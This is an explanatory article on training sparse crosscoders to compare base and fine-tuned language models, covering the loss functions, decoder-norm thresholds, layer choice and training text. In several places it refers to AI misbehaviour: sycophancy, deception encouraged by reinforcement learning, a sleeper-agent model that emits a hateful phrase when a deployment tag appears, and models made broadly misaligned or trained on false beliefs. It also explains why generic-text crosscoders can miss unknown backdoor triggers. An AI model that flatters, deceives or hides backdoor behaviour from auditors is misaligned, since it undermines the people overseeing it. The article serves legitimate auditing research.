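# Training crosscoders to compare a base language model with its fine-tuned version: the practical design choices

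## How a crosscoder compares a base model with its fine-tune

A crosscoder is a dictionary of concepts that researchers fit to the internal activity of two neural networks at once. Each entry holds one vector for each network, and the lengths of the two vectors give a first indication of whether both networks represent the concept or only one does. The usual pair is a base language model, trained only to predict text, and a fine-tuned version of it, such as a chat model made by training the base model further on conversations. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing, after the "diff" that shows programmers which lines differ between two versions of a file. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

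### Why look only at what changed

Programmers review a new version of a codebase by reading the changes. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) apply this approach to language models. They argue that as models grow more complex, knowing what changed between two of them becomes more valuable than studying each new one exhaustively. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018, before crosscoders existed, and describe the hope of reviewing a model's safety by examining how it differs from one already deployed.

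Fine-tuning suits this approach because it usually takes far less computation than pre-training, which gives the base model its general knowledge. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore expect the effects of fine-tuning to be limited in scope and easier to analyze than a full model. Work by Connor Kissane and others, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, gives this some support, because sparse dictionaries trained on a base model mostly carried over to its fine-tune. Problem behavior also tends to enter during fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues mention sycophancy (flattering the user, or agreeing too readily) and worry that long reinforcement learning runs could encourage deception.

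A reviewer could instead test how the fine-tuned model behaves, but a test covers only what its designer thought of. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest, as a hypothetical, that diffing might have flagged the excessive sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of standard evaluations in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, but their main result weakens the case for training a crosscoder. They find that simpler methods, in which a language model describes in plain words how two models differ, perform about as well as methods that use sparse dictionaries. A crosscoder is easier to justify when the reviewer wants a vector to add to the model's activations, or subtract from them, while watching how the output changes.

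### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has one vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector's value at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model that Minder and colleagues studied, an activation has 2,304 numbers.

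The individual numbers in an activation vector mean little on their own. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis), and that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition). Superposition is possible because the directions can overlap somewhat and few concepts are present on any one token. As a result, each number helps represent many concepts.

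A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to undo the packing. It has many more dictionary entries, called latents, than the activation has numbers, and it has to rebuild each activation from a small selection of them. For an activation $x$, the strength of latent $j$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ are

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$$

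Here $e_j$ is the latent's encoder vector, $d_j$ is its decoder vector, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over tokens, as

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\, \|d_j\|$$

The squared distance measures reconstruction error, and the sum penalizes every active latent. The penalty must include the length of $d_j$ because otherwise the optimizer could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking $f_j$ and stretching $d_j$ to compensate.

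Ideally, each latent responds to one recognizable concept, which a reader identifies from the passages where the latent is most active. The number of latents is the dictionary width, and dividing it by the length of the activation vector gives the expansion factor. Minder and colleagues used 73,728 latents for Gemma's activation vectors of length 2,304, an expansion factor of 32.

### One encoder and two decoders

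If we train a separate SAE on each model, their entries are hard to match, because SAE training is partly random and separate runs may not learn the same dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for SAEs trained on different layers of a model, and point out that a crosscoder matches the entries during training.

To train one, the researcher runs the same text through both models and records, for every token, an activation pair: the base model's vector $x^{\text{base}}$ and the chat model's vector $x^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder reads both vectors and produces a single strength per latent. In the notation above, the version that Minder and colleagues use is

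$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{dec,base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{dec,chat}}$$

Suppose a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 1 and a base decoder vector of length 0.2, and it activates with strength 5 on some token. It contributes a vector of length 5 to the chat reconstruction and one of length 1 to the base reconstruction. A crosscoder compares the models through the lengths of these decoder vectors, because training would tend to shrink the base vector toward zero if the concept were no use for reconstructing the base model's activations.

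The two decoder vectors may also point in different directions. Because they are active on the same tokens, a crosscoder can follow a concept that fine-tuning has rotated. It copes less well with a concept that both models have but use on different tokens, since both models share a single activation, $f_j$. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that a crosscoder cannot separate a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that merely becomes active in new places.

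The reconstruction loss adds up the errors for the two models:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2$$

Details of the loss and encoder vary between papers. Minder and colleagues weight each error by one half and print the norm without the square, so a sparsity coefficient copied from one paper into another's code may have quite a different effect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) averages the two encoder outputs instead of adding them, which is harmless because the encoder weights can absorb the factor of two.

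Reconstruction alone would not give a readable dictionary, because there are countless ways to build 4,608 numbers out of 73,728 vectors, and most of them use thousands of vectors at a time. Training therefore also needs a rule that keeps most latents at zero. One option is an L1 penalty, which extends the SAE's penalty by weighting each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors. The other is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch, k per token on average.

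### L0, explained variance and dead latents

Three figures describe how a training run went, and nearly every paper reports them.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Lower values mean shorter descriptions.

The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. For one of the models, with $t$ running over tokens and $\bar{x}$ the mean activation,

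$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the mean. It makes sense to compute the FVE separately for each model, because a pooled figure can hide a poor fit to one of them. Minder and colleagues report 88.1% for the base model and 87.0% for the chat model on held-out text, from a BatchTopK crosscoder with an L0 of about 100. Allowing more latents per token generally raises the FVE, so a fair comparison between two crosscoders requires a similar L0. The formula also needs checking, because the open-source code *crosscoder model diff replication* computes the ratio for each token and then averages, which gives extra weight to tokens whose activations lie near the mean.

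Even a high FVE is weak evidence that a crosscoder has captured the differences between the models. Kassem and colleagues point out that the changes from fine-tuning on a narrow task are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss. A crosscoder could therefore miss most of them and still have a high FVE.

A dead latent is one that has stopped activating, so it takes up dictionary space without being used. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a latent as dead if it has not activated for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, used a window of one million samples and found that some latents it had counted as dead did still activate, but far too rarely to be detected in that window. A reported share of dead latents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the window used.

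### The relative decoder norm

To sort latents into shared ones and ones that belong to a single model, researchers reduce the two decoder lengths to one number between 0 and 1, the relative decoder norm. Two formulas are in circulation. Writing $c$ for the length of the chat vector and $b$ for the length of the base vector, Minder and colleagues divide the difference by the larger of the two:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{c - b}{\max(c, b)}\right)$$

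Jiralerspong and Bricken take one model's simple share of the total, as does the replication code, which puts the chat model on top:

$$R = \frac{c}{c + b}$$

Both formulas give 0 when only the base vector is nonzero, 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length and 1 when only the chat vector is nonzero, but they differ at other length ratios. The latent described earlier, with a chat length of 1 and a base length of 0.2, scores ½ × (1 + 0.8) = 0.90 by the formula of Minder and colleagues and 1/1.2 = 0.83 by the simple share. A cut-off of 0.9 would include it under the first formula but exclude it under the second, so thresholds do not carry over between papers that use different formulas.

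When a latent's chat vector is longer than its base vector, the scaled form and the share both depend only on the ratio $r = b/c$. The scaled form equals $1 - r/2$, and the share equals $1/(1 + r)$.

| Base length as a fraction of chat length | Scaled by the larger norm | Simple share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
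| 0.053 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

It can be hard to tell which scale a paper uses. Minder et al. and Kassem et al. both credit their formula to Lindsey et al., but the formulas differ. Kassem et al. put the base model's norm in the numerator, so values near 1 mark base-model latents. Yet they pick their candidates for fine-tuning effects from the right tail, which would be the base model's end under the printed formula. Presumably they ranked latents by the fine-tuned model's share instead. Printing the two raw norms for a few latents shows which scale a codebase uses.

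The most common cut-offs come from Minder and colleagues and apply to the scaled form. A latent is base-only from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6 and chat-only from 0.9 to 1.0 (or "fine-tune-only" if the fine-tune is not a chat model). The gaps between these bands are deliberate, and latents that fall in them get no class. Minder and colleagues applied the bands to a crosscoder of 16,384 latents that Kissane and others had trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They counted 265 chat-only, 98 base-only and 14,652 shared latents, which left 1,369 in the gaps.

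Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a stricter rule, calling a latent exclusive only above 0.95 or below 0.05. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, they measure the simple share, so 0.95 requires a base vector no longer than about a nineteenth of the chat vector. The replication code uses a looser range for shared latents, from 0.3 to 0.7. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) replaces fixed cut-offs with a mixture model fitted to each run's distribution. This is sensible if the whole distribution has shifted to one side, but it moves the class boundaries between runs, so counts of chat-only latents from different runs aren't comparable.

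These classes describe only vector lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that in a standard crosscoder the shorter vector is almost never exactly zero. Minder and colleagues found that L1 training in particular produces many chat-only latents whose concept is also present in the base model. They use the term "chat-specific" only for chat-only latents that pass further tests.

### The first run, on Claude 3 Sonnet

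In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three obvious groups: latents specific to the base model, latents specific to the fine-tuned model, and shared latents. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, a little under half a percent of the dictionary.

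Some of the exclusive latents were suggestive. For instance, several base-only latents represented exchanges between a human and an assistant that clash with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The researchers said that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. They asked readers to treat the note like results shared at a lab meeting.

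Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each shared latent's two decoder vectors. Almost all the pairs were closely aligned, which suggests that the latent stands for the same concept in both models. For a few thousand latents, the correlation was very low or even negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model uses an existing concept in a new way in these cases, but did not investigate. If they were right, a reviewer who reads only the exclusive latents will miss part of what fine-tuning did.

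The experiment is mainly of historical interest. It showed that a crosscoder of this size could be trained and that its latents separate by decoder length. But Lindsey and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so the 4,000 to 5,000 latents on the fine-tuned side are not a count of the concepts that fine-tuning added.

### The training procedure as a list of decisions

The replication code runs the base model and the chat model on the same text and takes each token's pair of residual-stream vectors at the chosen layer. It discards the first token's pair and puts the rest into a shuffled buffer. Each training step draws 4,096 pairs, rescales them, encodes and decodes them, computes the loss and updates the crosscoder's weights. When half the buffer has been used, the code refills it with new pairs. Training on 400 million tokens takes just under 98,000 steps.

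Most of the judgment goes into choosing the settings, which appear below in the order the work requires them. The layer and the text come first because they determine which activations to collect, and changing either later means running both models again.

1. Choose the layer at which to read the two residual streams. Lindsey, Minder, Kassem and their colleagues all took a middle layer for their comparisons.
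2. Choose the text, meaning the proportions of web pages and conversations, and decide whether the conversations keep the chat model's template tokens, the special tokens that mark turns and speakers.
3. Decide how to scale the activations, so that the model with the longer vectors does not dominate the loss or distort the relative decoder norm.
4. Pick the sparsity objective, L1 or BatchTopK. This choice has a large influence on how far a chat-only label can be trusted.
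5. Set the dictionary width and the target L0.
6. Decide whether to reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models, or to leave the division between shared and exclusive latents to training.
7. Set the initial length of the decoder vectors and the treatment of dead latents, and check that the run fits the available compute. Minder and colleagues found the initial length crucial for convergence.
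8. Check the result. Start with the FVE for each model, the L0 and the share of dead latents, and then test whether the chat-only latents are really absent from the base model's activations.

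## Choosing the layer to read

Nearly every published comparison of a base model with its fine-tune reads the residual stream at one depth, near the middle of the model. Researchers have mostly chosen this depth by convention, but it limits what the crosscoder can find, because an activation depends only on the blocks below the depth where it is read. (A block is one transformer layer, made up of an attention step and a feed-forward network called the MLP.)

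| Model | Where the crosscoder reads | Blocks in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | output of block 13 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | layer 16 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | layer 12 | 24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B and its fine-tunes | mean of three adjacent layers, from 10–12 up to 24–26 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B and its fine-tunes | mean of three adjacent layers, from 19–21 up to 23–25 | 36 |
| SmolLM3-3B and its fine-tunes | mean of three adjacent layers, from 16–18 up to 18–20 | 36 |

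Minder and colleagues used the Gemma site. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DeepSeek model with GPT-OSS-20B, and needed two layer numbers because the models have different architectures. The last three rows come from *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, which picks the layers separately for each fine-tune. Lindsey and colleagues say only that they read the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Kassem and colleagues also give no layer numbers for their narrow fine-tunes, so readers can't reproduce their sites exactly from the paper.

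### One point with several names

Most code numbers the blocks from zero, and libraries differ in whether a layer number refers to a block's input or its output. The replication code for Gemma 2 2B reads at "resid_pre layer 14", the residual stream just before block 14. Minder's "layer 13" is the output of `layers[13]`. Block 13's output is block 14's input, so both names refer to the same vector, taken after 14 of the model's 26 blocks. In the Hugging Face Transformers library, this vector is `hidden_states[14]`, because the list begins with the token embeddings.

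Someone who copies the number 14 into code that records block outputs will read one block too late. The DeepSeek and GPT-OSS settings are ambiguous because Jiralerspong and Bricken give only a "layer index", so layer 16 could mean the activations after 16 or 17 of the 36 blocks.

Reading both models one block late does little harm, but reading the base model and the chat model at different points makes differences between layers look like differences between models. The result could be convincing. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on two places in a single model, the residual stream before an MLP and the vector that the MLP adds to it, the relative decoder norms fell into three clear groups, just as in a comparison of two models. A mismatch of one block should have a milder effect, since the stream after a block still contains what was there before. Mismatches can be caught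 in a few minutes by loading the base model in both slots and checking that the two recorded activations match for every token.

### The case for the middle

Minder and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, citing a 2025 paper by Oscar Skean and others. Kassem and colleagues cite both that paper and Minder's, so the two choices rest on the same justification. That justification is indirect, because a layer can hold a lot of information about the text without being the layer that fine-tuning changed most.

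The results from middle layers are a better argument for choosing them. At block 13 of Gemma, Minder and colleagues found latents for refusing harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings, so fairly abstract chat concepts are already present halfway through the model. Kassem and colleagues used a crosscoder variant designed for narrow fine-tunes and read a middle layer by default. They found latents that controlled the trained behavior in all ten models they tested. Neither group showed that another layer would have done worse.

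Those models had at most 9 billion parameters. The closest evidence on scale comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who trained one crosscoder on three models of increasing size, using ten evenly spaced layers from each, and looked at which layers tended to share latents. The early layers of all three models grouped together, as did the late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model separated from those of the larger two. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation emerge in the middle layers as models grow. This would favor reading the middle layers of large models too, but the analysis was very preliminary and compared models of different sizes rather than base models with their fine-tuned versions.

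### Where fine-tuning changes a model

Earlier research suggests reading a higher layer. Minder and colleagues cite five studies in which fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers and left the lower ones largely intact. Some of this work concerns BERT, a 2018 model that researchers usually fine-tuned for tasks such as classification, and it is unclear how far those results apply to chat training.

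The newer measurements in *Mechanistic Analysis* suggest that the best layer to read depends on the training method. The study trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's activations to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. In the original Llama-3.2-3B, the probe worked best at layer 11, with 84.4% accuracy. Training with the algorithms PPO and SimPO left the best layer at 11 and barely changed the accuracy, but training with a third, KTO, moved the best layer to 24 and raised the accuracy to 95.8%. All three fine-tunes started from the same model and used versions of the same preference dataset. For the KTO model, a crosscoder at the middle layer would sit ten blocks below the layer where the probe was most accurate.

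A large difference near the top is partly what the arithmetic of the residual stream would lead one to expect. If $w_i$ is the vector that block $i$ adds to the stream, the difference between the two models after block $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\ell = \Delta_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{i=0}^{\ell}\left(w_i^{\text{chat}} - w_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{embed}}$ is any difference in the token embeddings. Changes made low in the model stay in the stream unless a later block cancels them. Later blocks also receive altered inputs, so their outputs would differ even if fine-tuning had left their weights alone. The difference can therefore grow with depth even when fine-tuning changes every block by the same amount. The layer with the largest difference is also likely to be close to the output, where much of the stream concerns the choice of the next token. A crosscoder there may find latents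 for words that the chat model prefers, and miss the concept that led it to prefer them.

### What one layer leaves out

A crosscoder at block 13 of Gemma cannot detect changes that fine-tuning made in the 12 later blocks. Suppose both models represent "the user is asking for something dangerous" in the same way at block 13, and fine-tuning taught a later block to turn that concept into a refusal. The crosscoder will correctly show a shared latent, but it will not show that the models now use it differently.

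Some concepts may also appear and fade in layers before the one being read. In a crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on all the layers of an 18-layer model, most latents were strongest at one layer and weaker on either side. The decline was often gradual, and many latents kept a substantial decoder norm across most of the model. A middle layer should therefore capture a good share of them, though some only weakly.

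In the same experiment, the decoder directions drifted considerably from layer to layer, even where the latent remained strong. This matters for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the activations. A vector learned at block 13 should be added at block 13, and a failed steering test at block 20 is weak evidence about the latent.

Finally, one layer cannot show where a change began. The feature behind a chat-only latent at block 13 could have entered the residual stream at that block or any earlier one.

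### No clean layer sweep yet

None of the groups in this section reports the obvious experiment of training the same crosscoder at several depths of one base model and its fine-tune, then comparing the results. Minder and colleagues list as a limitation that they studied only the middle layers of small models. Kassem and colleagues varied the training data and the dictionary width but not the layer.

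The runs in *Mechanistic Analysis* come closest to a comparison across layers, because choosing layers by probe spread the Llama-3.2-3B crosscoders over much of the model. The crosscoders at layers 10 to 14 explained about 76% to 78% of the base model's variance, while the two late ones explained 71% (layers 23–25) and 69% (layers 24–26). The fine-tuning algorithm changed along with the layer, so these results don't establish that late layers are harder to reconstruct. The run at layers 24–26 used ORPO, which damaged the model, lowering its average score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. About 95% of the latents were dead in all of these runs, so the results are weak evidence for any conclusion.

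A probe finds the layer where one kind of information is easiest to read in one model, which may not be where two models differ. Also, in 6 of the 18 runs, the middle of the three crosscoder layers is not the layer that the study's probe table lists as best. The paper defines "best" by accuracy in one place and by a different score in another, which may explain some of the mismatches.

Averaging adjacent layers also complicates steering. The mean of the streams after blocks $\ell-1$, $\ell$ and $\ell+1$ equals the stream after block $\ell$ plus one third of $(w_{\ell+1} - w_\ell)$. The model never computes that vector, so no point in the model exactly matches the one where a decoder direction fitted to it should be added.

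### A cheap pilot

The literature does not settle which layer to read, so it makes sense to run a small test on the actual pair of models before starting a long training run. A few hundred conversations and some ordinary web text are enough to start with. Running each model once on the same tokens gives its activations at every layer.

First, measure how far apart the models are at each layer. The raw distance is misleading because residual vectors usually get longer with depth, so divide it by the variance of the chat model's activations:

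$$D_\ell = \frac{\sum_t \|x_{t,\ell}^{\text{chat}} - x_{t,\ell}^{\text{base}}\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_{t,\ell}^{\text{chat}} - \bar{x}_\ell^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

A few tokens with very long activation vectors can dominate the sums, so it is best to leave out the first token of each text and check for others. Jiralerspong and Bricken found activations in Qwen up to ten times as long as the median. Part of $D_\ell$ may also come from the chat model having longer vectors, as Minder and colleagues observed in Gemma, so the cosine similarity is worth plotting beside it. The layers where $D_\ell$ climbs steeply are a more useful guide than its maximum, which may just be at the last layer.

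The second step is to test which differences affect the output. We run the base model, replace its residual stream after block $\ell$ with the chat model's at every token position, and let the remaining base blocks finish the computation. We then use KL divergence to measure how far the resulting next-token predictions are from the chat model's own, and repeat this for each layer. The divergence should be almost as large as between the two unmodified models when the replacement is near the bottom, and should nearly vanish at the top. A good candidate is a layer by which the divergence has fallen much of the way, because the residual stream there already holds most of what makes the chat model's predictions different.

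If the gap stays wide until late, the important changes may happen in the upper blocks, or the base model's upper blocks may be unable to use what the chat model's lower blocks produce. Patching in the other direction helps to distinguish these cases. Minder and colleagues did this at block 13, putting base activations into the chat model and running the chat model's upper blocks on them. If that badly disrupts the predictions, the lower blocks did change in ways that matter. It also helps to score the opening of each response separately. In Minder and colleagues' experiment on 512 conversations, the KL divergence was more than three times as high on the first few response tokens as over whole responses.

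The third step is to train small crosscoders at the two or three best candidate layers, with identical settings and text, and compare how many chat-only latents at each layer are readable and change the output when used for steering. A narrow dictionary should be enough for this. Kassem and colleagues recovered much the same behaviors with an expansion factor of 5 as with 32. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a poor basis for choosing because the variance to explain differs between layers.

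Training at least two random seeds per layer is worthwhile, because with only one, ordinary training noise can look like an advantage of one layer over another. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one configuration with three seeds and found that some of their most interesting latents appeared in only two of the runs.

A higher layer is worth trying if the two models clearly behave differently but the crosscoder has almost no chat-only latents. If the chat-only latents mostly represent particular output words, a lower layer is worth trying.

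### Reading several layers at once

A crosscoder can also cover many layers, with a decoder vector for every combination of model and layer. This could show at what depth a concept becomes specific to the chat model. The main evidence on how much compute this takes is the 18-layer experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which used a single model and no fine-tune.

"Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing" compared one crosscoder trained on all 18 layers of a model with 18 separate SAEs, one per layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one latent could represent a concept that persisted across layers, while the SAEs had to learn it separately at each layer. But each crosscoder latent reads from and writes to all 18 layers, so it takes as much compute to train as 18 SAE latents. For the same training compute, the SAEs did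 better, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed roughly twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

The crosscoder described the whole model far more concisely than the separate SAEs did. It can represent a concept at every layer with one active latent, while the SAEs may need up to 18. Researchers who want to trace a computation through the model therefore have good reason to accept the crosscoder's tradeoffs.

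Lindsey and colleagues also looked for a compromise by restricting each latent to a window of neighboring layers. The loss changed steadily as the window widened, and no width offered an especially good tradeoff. They also tested a version in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It was slightly more compute-efficient than the full crosscoder and slightly less so than the SAEs, but it needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to perform as well.

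Memory is another obstacle. At the width Minder and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder on one layer of both models has about 680 million weights. A crosscoder on all 26 layers would have nearly 18 billion, about seven times as many as Gemma 2 2B.

For an ordinary base-to-chat comparison, separate crosscoders at two or three layers are more economical. Their latents are not matched across layers, so following a concept into later layers requires pairing them by hand or by how similarly they activate. This matters little when the aim is only to find what changed.

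## Mixing web and chat text, with or without template tokens

A crosscoder can learn a concept only if its training text makes the models represent it. This follows from how training updates a latent. For the chat model's decoder vector, the gradient of the squared reconstruction error is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j^{\text{chat}}} = -2\sum_t f_j(t)\left(x_t^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_t^{\text{chat}}\right)$$

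where $t$ runs over the tokens in the batch. Tokens on which latent $j$ has zero activation add nothing to the sum. If no training text contains a request that the chat model would refuse, no latent for refusal can form, however thoroughly fine-tuning taught the model to refuse.

A concept's frequency in the training mixture also affects whether the crosscoder learns a latent for it. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the chat model's activation on a fraction $q$ of chat tokens and never on web text, and chat text makes up a share $s$ of the mixture. A latent that captures the concept lowers the average squared error by about $s\,q\,a^2$. Halving the share of chat text halves that reduction, while the competition for dictionary space stays the same.

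Chat text covers the situations that chat training targeted, such as instructions, harmful requests and questions about the assistant itself. Web text adds breadth, so Kassem and colleagues include it even for very narrow fine-tunes. It also helps test supposed chat latents, because one that also fires on recipes and news articles probably represents something more general.

### The mixtures in use

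| Models compared | Web or specialist text | Conversations | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat (replication code) | the Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 400M tokens, half from each |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat (Minder) | FineWeb | LMSYS-Chat-1M | probably 100M tokens from each |
| Two pairs with different architectures | FineWeb | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 100M activation pairs, half from each |
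| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | medical text, 39M tokens | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 50M tokens | 89M tokens |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | mathematical reasoning traces, 50M tokens | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 50M tokens | 100M tokens |
| Ten narrow fine-tunes | FineWeb, plus the fine-tuning data where available | LMSYS-Chat-1M, plus replies from the models themselves | about 200M tokens |

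The Pile and FineWeb are large collections of text for pre-training language models, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations between people and various chatbots.

The second row needs a caveat because Minder and colleagues give their training data as 100M tokens from FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat, "respectively". This suggests 100M from each source, or 200M in all, but nothing else in the paper confirms it. They went through the data twice, so the crosscoder saw either 200M or 400M activation pairs. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained for 100,000 steps of 2,048 pairs, or about two passes over their 100M tokens. Counting repeated passes, the replication, Minder, Jiralerspong and Kassem runs all used between 200M and 400M pairs, which is a starting point for budgeting a new run on models of this size.

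An even split between web and chat text is the usual choice, but none of these groups compares it with other proportions. The split is better measured in tokens, since conversations and web pages differ in length. The replication code and Kassem and colleagues both use sequences of 1,024 tokens, which is enough for most short chats but would cut off the end of a long reasoning trace.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues ran the most direct test of what chat text contributes. They kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the base and fine-tuned models, and one suspicion was that too many human–assistant transcripts in the data were producing chatbot latents for both. Training on pre-training text without chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the split between the two models stayed about as even as before.

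The 20% may understate the value of chat text. These were L1 crosscoders, which produce many exclusive latents for concepts that both models have, and such latents needn't depend on conversations. Web text also contains dialogue, in interviews and forum threads. The count also doesn't show which latents disappeared, and losing a refusal latent would matter far more to a safety reviewer than losing a vague one.

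### Text for narrow fine-tunes

For their two specialist comparisons, Minder and colleagues replaced the web text with text from the relevant specialty. The medical text combined instructions, worked reasoning and research abstracts. Dropping web text was reasonable because the starting model in each pair had already been post-trained, so ordinary web text was unlikely to reveal differences between the two models.

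Even with suitable text, neither BatchTopK crosscoder had any latents above the 0.9 cut-off for fine-tune-only latents. Either the fine-tuning mostly adjusted concepts the base model already had, or its effects were too small for the crosscoders to separate, and this result doesn't show which.

A reviewer often lacks the fine-tuning data. Kassem and colleagues therefore repeated their crosscoder training without it, both for models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in a narrow domain and for a model trained to believe a false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas. They recovered latents with the same effects on behavior as before. This is encouraging, but the mixture still included replies written by the fine-tuned models, so the crosscoder may still have been trained on examples of the behavior.

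Hidden triggers are harder to detect. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. But a latent that fires on the tag can form only if the tag occurs in the crosscoder's training text, and a reviewer looking for an unknown backdoor does not know which trigger to include. Finding no sign of a backdoor with a crosscoder trained on generic text is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

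Newer abilities raise a milder version of the same problem. In another comparison by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, most of the exclusive latents concerned tool use and chatbot behavior. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a 2023 dataset of ordinary chats, so a crosscoder for a model that calls tools or reasons at length also needs transcripts of the model doing those things.

### Replies written by other models

The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from whichever chatbot the user was talking to. Minder and colleagues point out that these replies are out of distribution for Gemma, so Gemma would not normally produce them. This makes no difference to activations on the first user message, which Gemma processes before any reply. Activations on the reply come from Gemma processing another chatbot's words. If that chatbot complied with a request that Gemma would have refused, that conversation provides no activations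 from Gemma partway through a refusal for training the crosscoder.

Generating the replies with the chat model under study would make the training text better reflect the states the model reaches in use. It should give more examples of the model's own refusals, stock phrases and statements about itself. However, it would take much more computation, because the model has to generate tokens one at a time instead of processing a whole text at once. It could also bias the comparison, since every reply would be typical of the chat model and less typical of the base model.

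For part of their mixed training data, Kassem and colleagues sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran every text through both models. These prompts and replies total about 20M tokens, or roughly 100 tokens per pair, and make up a tenth of the training data. Because the fine-tuned model generated half of the replies, its new behaviors appear in the text even when the prompt is unrelated to the fine-tuning topic.

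It is unclear how much the source of the replies matters for an ordinary chat model. Minder and colleagues took one of their crosscoders, trained on LMSYS-Chat, and tested it on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat and on 512 conversations with replies from Gemma itself. The results were qualitatively similar, but they did not train a second crosscoder on Gemma's own replies for comparison. Adding conversations with replies from the models under study, up to around a tenth of the training tokens as in Kassem and colleagues' mixture, seems a sensible precaution.

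### Four ways to format a conversation

A chat model normally reads conversations in an official template. In Gemma's template, each turn starts with a special token, the speaker's role and a line break, and ends with another special token. The base model had little or no reason to learn these markers. Whoever trains the crosscoder has four options.

| Format | Token alignment | Base model | Chat model |
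|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | exact | reads ordinary text but must guess who is speaking | may not behave like an assistant |
| Plain "User" and "Assistant" labels | exact | reads a familiar kind of transcript | can tell the roles apart but lacks its usual markers |
| Official template in both models | exact if both tokenizers have the markers | may meet tokens it never learned to use | reads its normal input |
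| Official template in the chat model only | lost, and needs repair | reads ordinary text or plain labels | reads its normal input |

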